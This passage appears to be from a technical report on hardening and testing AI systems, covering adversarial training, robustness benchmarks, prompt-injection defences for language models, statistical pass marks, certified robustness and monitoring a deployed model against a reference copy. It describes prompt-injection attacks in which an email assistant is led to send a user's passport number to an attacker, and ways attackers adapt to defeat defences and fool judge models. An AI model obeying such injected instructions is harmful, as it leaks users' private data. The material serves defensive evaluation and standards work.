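Here w is the model's weights, L the loss, xᵢ a training input, yᵢ its correct answer and δ a change to the input. S is the set of changes that the threat model allows. For small images, S often contains every change that moves each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The attacker chooses δ to maximise the loss, and the developer chooses w to make that maximum as small as possible. If the result were close to zero, no change in S would fool the model on the training inputs. The calculation doesn't include changes outside S, so the choice of S determines what the training is meant to protect against.

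In a linear model, one can calculate exactly the worst change an attacker can make to an input. Suppose a model has weights (2, −1) and answers +1 when its score is positive and −1 when it is negative. For the input (1, 0.5), the score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. The correct label is +1, so the margin (the score times the label) is 1.5. An attacker who can change each feature by up to ε does the most damage by lowering the first by ε and raising the second by ε, which cuts the margin by ε(|2| + |−1|) = 3ε. With ε = 0.4, the input becomes (0.6, 0.9) and the margin falls to 0.3, so the model still answers correctly. With ε = 0.6, the input becomes (0.4, 1.1) and the margin falls to −0.3, so the model answers incorrectly.

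Adversarial training then updates the weights using the altered input. With the loss max(0, 1 − margin) and a step size of 0.5, the update adds half of (0.4, 1.1) to the weights, which become (2.2, −0.45). The margin on the original input rises to 1.975. A change of 0.6 per feature now reduces the margin only to 0.385, which is still positive, so the attack fails.

The update can also make the model misclassify a genuine input. Suppose the data include another input, (0.4, 1), whose correct label is −1. The old weights gave it a score of −0.2, which was right, but the new ones give it 0.43, which is wrong. This input lies within 0.6 of the first on both features, so no model could classify it correctly and also resist every change of that size to the first input. The developer's chosen set S is therefore too large for the data.

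The same arithmetic explains why changes too small to see can fool an image model. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 values. If a linear model's weights have an average size of 0.05 and the attacker moves every value by 8/255, the score shifts by 3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255, or about 4.8.

### One training step and its cost

For a neural network, finding the exact worst change is usually impractical, so developers search for a bad one with projected gradient descent (PGD). One training step goes as follows:

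1. Take a batch of training images and add a small random change to each, within the limits of S.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to each colour value, which shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss.
3. Move every value by a small fixed amount α in the harmful direction: δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ₓL).
4. Pull back any value that has gone past the limit. This is the "projected" part.
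5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, typically ten times in all.
6. Calculate the loss on the altered images and update the weights once: w ← w − η · (average of ∇_w L), where η is the step size.

A common choice is a limit of 8/255 with a step size α of 2/255. Ten steps can then cover 20/255, enough to cross the whole allowed range of 16/255. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that it kept reaching similar losses. This suggests, but does not prove, that the search rarely misses a much worse change of the kind that gradients can find.

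An ordinary training step sends a batch through the network once (a forward pass) and traces the error back once (a backward pass). Each attack step adds another pair of passes, so training with ten attack steps per update takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) count the operations in more detail and find that an adversarial training step takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. A normal backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, but an attack step skips the gradients for the weights, so its backward pass takes only about as much as one. Ten attack steps are therefore equivalent to 20 forward passes. Their loss function, which also compares the model's outputs on the clean and altered images, brings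 the total to 27, compared with 3 for an ordinary step.

For a small intrusion detector that trains in an hour, either figure means leaving the machine running overnight. For large networks, the extra computation is a serious obstacle, partly because robust models need to be bigger and train on more data. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks trained against PGD learned nothing useful and gave the same answer to every image. The best model of Bartoldson and colleagues only sorts tiny images into ten classes, but it trained on 300 million synthetic images and used more than 10^21 operations. That is about a twentieth of the estimate given earlier for a language model with 13 billion weights.

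Attacking with a single large step saves computation by reducing eleven pairs of passes to two. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network this way and allowed large changes to the inputs, it learned to recognise the single-step attacks but had no resistance to PGD. Single-step training worked better when the allowed changes were small. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) likewise calls PGD the preferred method because single-step training proved insufficient against PGD attacks.

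Later shortcuts avoid complete failure but give up some protection. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one. A method called You Only Propagate Once, which skips most of the repeated passes, scores 44.83%. A network of the same design trained with full PGD scores 53.08%, but it also used a different loss function, which may explain part of the gap.

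### What image classifiers have achieved

The first strong results came from Mądry and colleagues in 2017. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their network classified 98.8% of ordinary images correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. With ordinary training, the same CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of ordinary images correctly.

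The best robust accuracy RobustBench now lists for CIFAR-10 is 73.71%, from a model by Bartoldson and colleagues that classifies 93.68% of ordinary images correctly. An ordinarily trained network in the same table scores 94.78% on ordinary images and 0% under attack. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes, the best robust accuracy is 59.68%, with the attacker allowed to change each colour value by only 4/255.

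Adversarial training works, but the best CIFAR-10 model still fails on about a quarter of attacked images. Progress on this benchmark has also slowed. Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024.

More computing power alone will not close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a formula to the results. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, a billion times what their best model used. In a small test, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked images, because some of the changes had made the picture look like something else. The two nearby inputs in the linear example pose the same problem. A pass mark of 100% would therefore sometimes require a model to give an answer that people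 would call wrong.

### The loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs

Papers on robust models usually report accuracy on ordinary images, but not what the same network would have scored with ordinary training. Bunzel estimated the difference for 184 models in four RobustBench categories. The average loss of accuracy was 3.5 percentage points for a weaker kind of attack on CIFAR-10, 8.5 points on ImageNet, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. These were the lowest and highest averages, with ImageNet in between. For about half of the models, Bunzel used the published score of a similar network, but restricting the comparison to exact matches gave a similar range, from 4.0 to 14.0 points.

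The accuracy lost by choosing a robust model also depends on which ordinary model the buyer could have used instead. The leading robust model for CIFAR-10 scores nearly six points below the best ordinary model, which reaches 99.5%. The gap is only 1.1 points against the ordinary network in the RobustBench table, but that network is much smaller than the robust model.

Whether the protection is worth this loss depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. Suppose adversarial training loses g points on ordinary inputs and gains r points on attacked ones, and an error on an attacked input does k times as much harm as an ordinary error. The training reduces total harm if attacks make up more than g/(g + kr) of all inputs. In Bunzel's main CIFAR-10 category, g averages 7.6 and r averages 53.4. If all errors are equally harmful, attacks would have to make up about one input in eight.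 If an error under attack is a hundred times as harmful, one in 700 is enough. The water company's intrusion detector may receive far fewer attacks than that, but a missed intrusion could do many thousands of times as much harm as a false alarm.

### Attacks outside the threat model

A model trained against one kind of change may have little protection against another. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network held up well until the changes exceeded the size used in training, and then its accuracy dropped sharply. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models against several ways of limiting the attacker and reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points. This figure should be considered approximate, because the paper reports a higher robust accuracy than RobustBench for at least one model (64.58% versus 60.73%).

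Adversarial training can also make a model less accurate under some natural disturbances. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network classified 74.4% of images correctly in simulated heavy fog, while three adversarially trained networks classified only 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. They add that adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of disturbance, so fog is an unfavourable case. Still, anyone training a road-sign classifier this way would want to test it in bad weather.

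The usual image threat model also leaves out the 2019 article's own examples. The standard set S lets the attacker change every pixel, but only slightly, while specially made spectacles change a small part of the picture a great deal. A developer worried about this attack has to train on images of people wearing such spectacles, or on images with similar patches.

### Malware and intrusion detectors

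AI security systems often take programs or network traffic as input, and attackers can alter these too. *Securing AI-based Security Systems* (Scott-Hayward, 2022) describes how an intruder with no access to a detector's model could generate traffic whose features resemble those of harmless traffic.

Programs and network traffic must still work after an attacker alters them, so the attacker has less freedom than with images. Arbitrary changes to a program's bytes will probably make it crash, but a malware author can append data that the program never reads, or replace instructions with others that have the same effect. An intruder on the pump network can pad packets, add delays or spread commands over several connections, but the pumps must still receive valid commands. Many features are also linked. Padding raises both the average packet size and the total volume, so a PGD step that changes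 each feature separately may produce a combination of values that no real traffic could have.

For such a detector, S is better defined as a list of operations than as a numerical limit. The size of a change matters less, since a malware author can append as much unused data as they like. The attacking program tries combinations of padding, delays and splitting, checks that the result still works, and keeps the version that the detector rates as most harmless. This is slower than following a gradient, because checking a program may mean running it on an isolated machine.

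In the linear example, if the attacker can change each feature j by up to εⱼ, the margin falls by Σ εⱼ|wⱼ|. Training therefore pushes the weight of a feature towards zero if the attacker can change it at will, because its εⱼ is huge. A feature that the attacker cannot change adds nothing to the sum, so the model can rely on it freely. Scott-Hayward lists training on features that attackers cannot manipulate as a separate technique, and for small detectors it may need fewer resources. The water company's detector could give little weight to packet timing, which an intruder can easily vary, and more to commands that change a pump's speed, which an intruder must send to tamper with the pumps.

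There is less evidence for security systems than for images. RobustBench covers only image classifiers, and Scott-Hayward called for more research into benchmarks for security systems. She also warned that strong adversarial examples do not prepare a detector for an entirely new kind of attack. The image results therefore support the 2019 requirement mostly by analogy.

### Training language models against prompt injection

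Attacks on language models consist of text. Words cannot change by a small fraction, so PGD does not apply directly, and S, the set of allowed changes, is hard to define. A stranger who emails a company's assistant can write anything. Some emails will contain legitimate requests that the user would want the assistant to notice, and no limit on the number of changed words separates these from attacks. Developers therefore define an attack by its result, such as the model sending private data to an outsider, and use automated attackers to search for text that produces it.

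Google DeepMind trained its Gemini 2.5 model in this way. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes an assistant that can read and send email. The user asks for a summary of the latest message, which an attacker has written. The attack succeeds if the assistant makes a correctly formed tool call that sends private information, such as a passport number, to the attacker. The attacker does not know this information in advance and needs a text that works on many users, so a program optimises the text over a collection of invented conversations. Against an undefended version of Gemini 2.0, a highly successful text cost less than $10 to produce.

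To build the training data, the team first generated varied conversations involving different tools and kinds of private information. Automated attackers then produced thousands of texts that fooled the model. Finally, the team added a warning to the prompt, generated a response to each text, and kept only responses in which the model did what the user had asked and ignored the attacker. They fine-tuned the model on these examples and also used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good responses.

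They then ran fresh attacks against the new model. The table shows what share of attempts to steal a passport number succeeded. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Automated attacker | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (writes natural language) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic (writes natural language) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
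| Beam search (adds random-looking tokens) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, which matches the average difference of 47 percentage points between the columns. A real attacker would use the best method available, however, and the highest success rate of any method fell from 99.8% to 53.6% for email and only from 100% to 94.6% for the calendar. The training nearly eliminated the gibberish attacks but did much less against fluent text. The comparison also spans two generations of the model, so it does not isolate the effect of the training. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability made it easier to attack in natural language, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better.

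The new model looked much more robust when tested with attacks prepared against the old one. On 1,799 such prompts, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. This test alone would have overstated the new model's resistance, so robustness tests need attacks adapted to the model under test.

Shi and colleagues found no noticeable loss of general ability, citing a public leaderboard on which the model matched other top models. That shows the model was still competitive, but not what it would have scored without the adversarial examples. They call adversarial training necessary but not sufficient. In the calendar test, TAP's success rate was 94.6% with adversarial training alone, 10.8% with only a warning in the older model's prompt, and 6.2% with both. The warning may have suited this simple test unusually well, and it would hinder users who wanted to share the information.

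### Meta SecAlign

Developers with access to a model's weights can add such training themselves. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several open-weight models, including Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. Their method gives outside text its own message type, separate from the user's instructions, and trains the model to ignore any instructions found there. In one example, the user asks for a recipe for a dish, and the outside text contains the word "Omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The model should give an omelette recipe and ignore the question.

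The training makes the good response more likely and the bad one less likely, compared with the original model. For an input x with good response y₊ and bad response y₋, it minimises

−log σ( β log[π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x)] )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the original.

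An earlier version of the method, SecAlign, always put the injected instruction at the end of the outside text. Chen and colleagues found that models trained this way learned to ignore the last instruction, even when it came from the user. In AgentDojo, a test in which models use tools such as email and files, one such model completed only 15.5% of tasks and sometimes returned an empty answer. When the team put about half of the injections at the beginning instead, the model completed 84.5%. They also used the original model to generate the good and bad responses for training, so that the training would not push it towards another model's style.

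The improved training reduced the success rate of attacks on Llama 3.3 from 14.7% to 1.9% in AgentDojo and from 53.8% to 0.5% in InjecAgent, another test of models that use tools. The largest loss of ability on any benchmark was 2.7 percentage points.

These results look much better than Gemini's, but they come from fixed attacks, which had also made Gemini 2.5 look safer than it was. Chen and colleagues trained only on simple injections and report that their models also resist attacks adapted to the model better than SecAlign does. But SecAlign is a weaker defence, so beating it doesn't guarantee security. Even if each attempt had only an independent 1.9% chance of success, an attacker who sent 100 emails would have about an 85% chance of succeeding at least once. The method also relies on the surrounding software to label outside text correctly, and it doesn't protect against a malicious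 user.

An operator can use adversarial training to make prompt injection harder, but should still limit what the model may do. For example, a hospital that drafts discharge letters with a supplier's model and cannot retrain it can ask the supplier for results from attacks adapted to the model's defences, and make sure that the model cannot send a letter by itself.

### Whether standards should mandate it

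The strongest argument for a mandate is that an ordinarily trained image classifier has 0% accuracy against a capable attacker in the RobustBench tables. Firms that compete on price and ordinary accuracy have little reason to give up several points of accuracy for a benefit that customers cannot see. Scott-Hayward describes current practice as "ad hoc" and considers the omission of adversarial training and similar techniques from AI-based security systems "unacceptable". A mandate would also be easy to audit, and developers would have to specify what the attacker may change before they could carry out the training.

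Two developers can both use adversarial training and get very different results. The single-step networks of Mądry and colleagues would have met a rule that required only adversarial training, despite having no resistance to PGD. The SecAlign models would have met it too, although they performed badly on agent tasks. This is why the 2019 article's proposal also included a level of refinement. For images, a standard could specify the size of the allowed change, the number of attack steps and the number of restarts. No similar scale exists for emails or network traffic, and any figures in a standard would soon be out of date. Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps for CIFAR-10 in 2017, and ten later became common.

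A mandate for adversarial training may also require the wrong measure, because limiting a language model's permissions or choosing a detector's features well may prevent more harm than months of such training.

The alternative is to require a result and let the provider choose the method. The draft European standard from CEN-CENELEC tends towards this approach. It has a clause on required outcomes and is meant to give objective criteria for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. However, it defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which could be a problem for security software. A malicious program with a large amount of harmless data appended might not fit that definition, so a provider should name such attacks in its threat model.

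Requiring an outcome works only if the test for it is reliable. A standard that accepted the 18% from old attacks would have passed Gemini 2.5 on a misleading number. For procurement, Scott-Hayward proposes that evidence of a robustness evaluation be a minimum condition for accepting an AI-based security system. The supplier would have to provide the evidence, but the condition would not prescribe a technique.

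On balance, requiring outcomes is the better rule, and adversarial training should be the expected method wherever a developer can define the allowed changes. A supplier that doesn't use it should have to explain what it did instead. This keeps most of what Taddeo and colleagues wanted, because the level of refinement becomes part of the test and the supplier has to train the model thoroughly enough to pass.

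The results of Mądry and colleagues also give some support to the 2019 article's requirement to develop the model in house. Under the same seven-step attack, their CIFAR-10 network was 50.0% accurate when the attacker had its weights and 64.2% accurate when the attacker had only a separately trained copy. Keeping the weights secret therefore helps, but it does not replace adversarial training.

The water company's contract for its intrusion detector could require the supplier to list the changes to traffic that it trained the model against, such as padding and delays up to stated limits. The supplier would also report the detection rate and the number of false alarms with and without adversarial training, and repeat the attacks against each new version of the model.

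## Testing robustness and setting a pass mark

In a robustness test, testers attack a finished system and count how often they succeed. The count is useful only if they have decided beforehand which attacks matter and how many successes are too many. Clause 11 of the draft European standard from CEN-CENELEC covers these decisions. Its first heading is "life cycle triggers", the events that call for a test. Separate headings follow for tests of poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality attacks and the exploitation of models or algorithms. The last two headings are red-team testing, in which people play the attacker, and acceptance criteria. The contents list is free, but the full draft costs at least €149.80 in Germany.

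### How to run a test

The tester starts by turning the threat model into countable events. For the water company's intrusion detector, one event might be an intruder sending a disguised command to change a pump's speed without triggering an alert within a minute. ETSI recommends that threat models also cover data poisoning and attempts to extract training data. A tester can check resistance to poisoning by adding fake records to a copy of the training data, retraining the model and measuring the change.

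The tester must next decide how much to assume the attacker knows. An ETSI technical report, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI*, has a separate group of techniques for attackers with no knowledge of the model, who can only send inputs and watch the outputs. Other attackers can read the weights and follow gradients. The assumption can change the test result considerably, as Mądry and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and lacks only the passwords and keys. If the detector's supplier started from a public model, the test should also assume that the attacker has similar weights.

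The plan should also state what resources the attacker is assumed to have. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues against considering a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary AI chips could defeat it in a day.

The tester should then choose attacks that suit the defence. If the supplier trained the detector against padding up to a certain limit, the tester should exceed that limit and combine the padding with delays. If a filter screens the messages that reach a language model, the tester has to attack the filter and the model together, because a message that gets past only one of them does no harm.

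The organisation sets the pass mark before testing starts, because people who already know a result are tempted to call it acceptable. The pass mark also needs a limit on false alarms. Without one, a detector that raised an alert for every packet would pass because it caught every attack, but staff would soon switch it off.

ETSI's standard recommends, but does not require, independent testers with skills relevant to the system. Developers should try to break their own defence first, because they know where it is weak. But they also want it to pass, so someone else should run the test that decides whether it does.

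The organisation should repeat the test after every major update. ETSI recommends treating a major update as a new version of the model, but does not define "major". The definition of "configuration" in the CEN-CENELEC draft is a practical guide to which changes matter. It covers parameters, system prompts, execution settings and integration settings that influence the model's behaviour, and a change to any of these could affect the test result. A customer of a hosted model may not learn of a change until after it happens. ETSI therefore suggests that developers offer preview access or numbered versions, so that customers can test before they switch.

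### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates robustness

Many developers test against a published list of attacks. Running the list takes little effort, and any attack that succeeds reveals a real weakness. The test is much less informative when the attacks fail. Most of them are on the list because they worked against earlier systems, and the developer may have trained the new system on them. A real attacker can study the new defence and discard any attack it stops. That is why Gemini 2.5 looked much safer against old attacks than against new ones.

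Nasr and colleagues found that most of the 12 published language-model defences they tested, including Meta SecAlign, failed against attackers who adapted to them, although most had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The 1.9% attack success rate that Chen and colleagues measured for Meta SecAlign should therefore not reassure anyone who expects a determined attacker.

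A fixed list is still worth keeping for one purpose. Running it after each update shows whether an old weakness has returned.

The scoring method can also make a system look safer than it is. Developers often use a second language model to judge whether an attack worked, and Nasr and colleagues warn that attacks can fool these judges too. If the judge recognised only 80% of successful attacks, the true success rate would be a quarter higher than reported. Testers can avoid this by counting actions, such as an email sent to an outside address, or by having people check the results.

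### The arithmetic of a pass mark

Suppose a tester sends an email assistant 300 malicious messages and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The largest p for which this chance is still 5% is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300, p is 0.0099, or about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time, so the tester can state with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 1%.

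Even with an attack success rate of 1%, an attacker who can try many times is likely to succeed. The chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Trials without a success | Highest plausible success rate (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
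| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 1.0% |

Working backwards from the harm is a better way to set the pass mark. If the hospital would accept a 5% chance that an attacker succeeds within 100 attempts, each attempt may succeed at most 0.05% of the time, and showing this takes about 5,800 trials without a success. Limiting the number of attempts may be easier. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker limited to ten messages has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once, though a per-sender limit does little against someone with many addresses.

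A pass mark of zero successful attacks in 300 trials will also fail some good systems. A system with a true attack success rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of failing. The plan can allow one successful attack instead, but the test then needs 473 trials to support the same 1% limit.

The plan also has to state the number of trials and the rule for repeating them. A system with a true rate of 1% has only a 5% chance of a clean run of 300 trials. But a supplier who ran the test up to 14 times without disclosing it would get at least one clean run about half the time, and could report only that one.

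### Where the independence assumption fails

Testers often produce 300 attacks by rewording a much smaller number. If they write ten versions each of 30 messages, and all ten versions of a message always succeed or fail together, the test amounts to 30 trials. The highest plausible success rate is then 9.5%, not 1%.

Real attempts are not independent either. An attacker learns from each failure, so the hundredth attempt may be far more likely to succeed than the first. An average of 1% can also mean that one message in a hundred works every time. An attacker who finds that message can send it to every user of the system, and the 63% calculation no longer applies.

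The most serious problem is that the 1% limit applies only to the kind of attack the tester used. The tester can generalize from 300 sampled messages to others produced in the same way, but a real attacker may write something quite different. Running more trials with a weak attack makes the estimate of its success rate more precise, but doesn't measure how well the system resists stronger attacks.

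One remedy is to count a whole search as a single trial. The tester gives an automated attacker a fixed number of queries to break the system on one task, records whether it succeeded, and starts again on an unrelated task. Each trial takes more queries, but the attacker does its learning within the trial, and the measured success rate is closer to what a persistent attacker would achieve.

### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

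Certified robustness replaces sampled attacks with a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input up to a certain size will alter the model's answer. For a linear model, this guarantee is easy to calculate. The earlier example had weights (2, −1) and a score of 1.5. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared parts, so the weight vector has length √5. Dividing the score by √5 gives 0.67, and no input change shorter than that can alter the answer.

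Large neural networks have no such simple formula. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, get around this by putting the network inside a vote. They make many copies of the input, add random noise to every value in each copy, and let the network classify them all. The class with the most votes is the answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the top two classes receive shares p_A and p_B of the votes, no change shorter than

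R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64.

The guarantee works because the noise is much larger than the attacker's change. The noisy copies of an altered image largely overlap with those of the original, so the votes can't shift far. In this example, a change of length 0.3 can reduce the winning share from 90% to 75% at most, and the share can't fall to 50% until the length reaches 0.64. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it applies to networks of any size.

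Nobody can compute the shares exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them from 100,000 noisy copies and use a cautious lower limit for p_A. They accept a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time. A prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the method abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can deliberately cause close votes, so the operator of a detector has to decide whether an abstention should raise an alarm.

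### Small changes and changes of meaning

A certificate limits the distance between two inputs, which is a poor measure of what an attacker can do. On a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a radius of 0.64 can change one value by 163 of its 255 levels, or a thousand values by about 5 levels each. Spectacles that changed 2,000 pixels by 100 levels in every colour would move the input a distance of 30, far outside the guarantee.

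Even the standard benchmark attacks can exceed these radii. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels gives a change of length 1.74. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) certifies only 8.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1.75, whereas the best adversarially trained model withstands the 8-level attacks on 73.7%. This comparison puts certification at a disadvantage, because a radius of 1.75 also covers many changes that the benchmark forbids. Still, a buyer who needs protection against 8-level changes gets much less from this certificate than from adversarial training.

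Distance is an even worse guide for text. Deleting "not" from an instruction reverses its meaning, while a complete rewrite can leave the meaning unchanged. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) notes that the Gaussian noise used for images does not apply to text, and proposes randomly removing parts of the text instead. Such a certificate can limit the effect of a certain number of edits, but it does not cover a stranger's new message to an email assistant, because there is no original to measure edits against.

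### The state of certification in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with a guarantee that holds to at least the stated radius. The table gives results for ImageNet at a radius of 1.0. Sun and colleagues report the second and third rows. The method in the second row uses a separate model to remove the noise before classification, and their own method, in the third row, also chooses the noise level for each image.

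| Method | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 | Chance that a certificate is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 57% | 37% | 0.1% |
| Smoothing with noise removal | 74.4% | 52.4% | 0.1% |
| Smoothing with a noise level for each image (2025) | 74.0% | 48.0% | 0.1% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 41.0% | 22.4% | None |

Choosing the noise for each image helps mainly at larger radii. At a radius of 2.0, Sun and colleagues' method certifies 17.0% of images, while a fixed noise level of 0.5 certifies none. Their method takes 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation and reports certification nearly ten times as fast.

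Other methods analyse the network itself. According to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), most formal verification handles only models much smaller than those used in practice. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid this problem in *LipNeXt* by designing the network so that no layer can enlarge a change to its input. The winning class's lead then gives a guaranteed radius directly, as in the linear example, without sampling or any chance of a wrong certificate. They scaled this design to two billion weights, but its accuracy on ordinary images is still far below that of the smoothed models.

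*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) also applies certification to network security. It finds that robustness measured with actual attacks was higher than certified accuracy in every test, by up to 30 points. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because certified accuracy counts ordinary mistakes and abstentions as failures, while measured robustness leaves out inputs that the model already got wrong. The attacks were also prepared against a different model. A stronger attack adapted to the tested model might have narrowed the gap, so the water company shouldn't treat those 30 points as a safety margin.

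Guarantees for language models are weaker still. An early defence called SmoothLLM randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the responses. Its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this rarely holds, because attack success rates fall gradually as more characters change. It proposes a probabilistic guarantee based on the measured decline. That guarantee depends on which attacks were measured, so a new kind of attack could invalidate it.

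### Returning to the claim that testing is infeasible

Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi had doubts about testing because it is impossible to try every disturbance of every input. The small greyscale image described earlier has 10^374 one-shade variants, too many to test, but the largest of those changes has a length of only 28/255, or 0.11. A smoothing certificate with a radius of 0.64 therefore covers all of them, and it can be computed from 100,000 noisy copies of the image.

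The certificate applies to one image, so it does not show how the system will treat images it has not seen. If a sample of test images resembles those in use, the share of the sample that a tester can certify is an estimate of the share of images in use that will be safe from small changes. Sampling can also give an upper limit on how often a specified kind of attack succeeds, as in the 300-message test.

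Red-teaming is the only one of these approaches that looks for attacks nobody has specified. In a comparison by Nasr and colleagues on selected defences, human testers collectively succeeded in every scenario, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. Their competition had more than 500 participants, so a buyer who hires two testers for a week should expect to find less. A red team that finds nothing does not establish a success rate, but the developer can fix each weakness it does find before release.

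The 2019 conclusion that tests reveal little, if anything, about robustness is therefore too strong for image classifiers that face small, well-defined changes to their inputs. It still holds for backdoors, and it is closer to the truth for language models that read strangers' messages, where tests are good at finding weaknesses but can't reliably rule them out.

### What a test report should state

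The CEN-CENELEC draft has a clause on documenting technical measures and testing. The following list is a practical suggestion for what a buyer needs.

| The report should state | Why the buyer needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact version, settings and system prompt, and the date | To check that the tested system is the one on sale |
| The threat model, including attacks left out | To see whether it covers the buyer's own likely attackers |
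| The attacker's knowledge, queries and computing time | To judge whether a real attacker could do more |
| How the testers adapted the attacks to the defence | To tell a serious attempt from a fixed list |
| What counts as one trial and as a success, and who or what judged it | To interpret the success rate |
| Trials and successes for each attack, with the highest plausible rate | To find the worst result, which an average can hide |
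| How many of the attacks were unrelated to each other | To check whether 300 trials were really 30 |
| The pass mark, when it was set, and every run of the test | To rule out a convenient pass mark or a selected result |
| Accuracy and false alarms on ordinary inputs | To see what the protection costs |
| For certificates, the type of change, radius, share of inputs and chance of error | To know which changes the guarantee covers |
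| Who carried out the test and who paid | To judge independence |

A supplier's claim that its detector "stops 99% of attacks" covers almost none of these points. The water company would learn much more from a statement that independent testers had the weights and two weeks, tried 300 unrelated ways of disguising a pump command, and got two past the detector, which raised four false alarms a day on ordinary traffic. With two successes in 300 trials, the attacks' true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 2.1%, so the detector would fail a 1% pass mark even though the measured rate was 0.7%.

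ETSI's standard only recommends that developers share their test findings with operators. A buyer who wants the full report, including the failed runs, should therefore ask for it in the contract.

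## Comparing the running system with a reference copy

A test report describes a system as it was on the day of the test. Later, an intruder may alter the weights, an update may go wrong, or the system may start to receive unfamiliar inputs. To catch such changes, the provider continuously compares the deployed system with a reference copy, which Taddeo and colleagues call a clone. The baseline for this comparison includes the copy's responses to simulated attacks.

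The paper stresses that the copy is not a simulation, or "digital twin". A simulation would differ from the original in small ways even without an attack, and staff could not tell those differences from tampering. The paper also calls for divergences to produce "degrees of security alerts", so a small one might go into a daily review while a large one alerts someone immediately.

The 2019 article does not specify what to compare. A provider can replay live inputs through the copy and compare the answers one by one, or it can compare overall statistics of how the two systems behave.

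### Replaying live inputs

Replay is simple for the water company's intrusion detector. A recorder saves each connection and the score the detector gave it, and the copy scores the same connection. The divergence is the absolute difference between the two scores, |s_live − s_copy|, and the simplest test is whether only one system raised an alert. The recorder should sit outside the deployed machine, because an intruder who controls that machine could log the correct score and send out a different one.

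Language models are harder to replay because they choose each token partly at random, and one different token can change everything that follows. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) deals with both problems. The deployed system and the copy use the same random seed, and the copy reads the deployed system's answer instead of writing its own. At each position, the copy calculates which token it would have chosen after the same preceding text.

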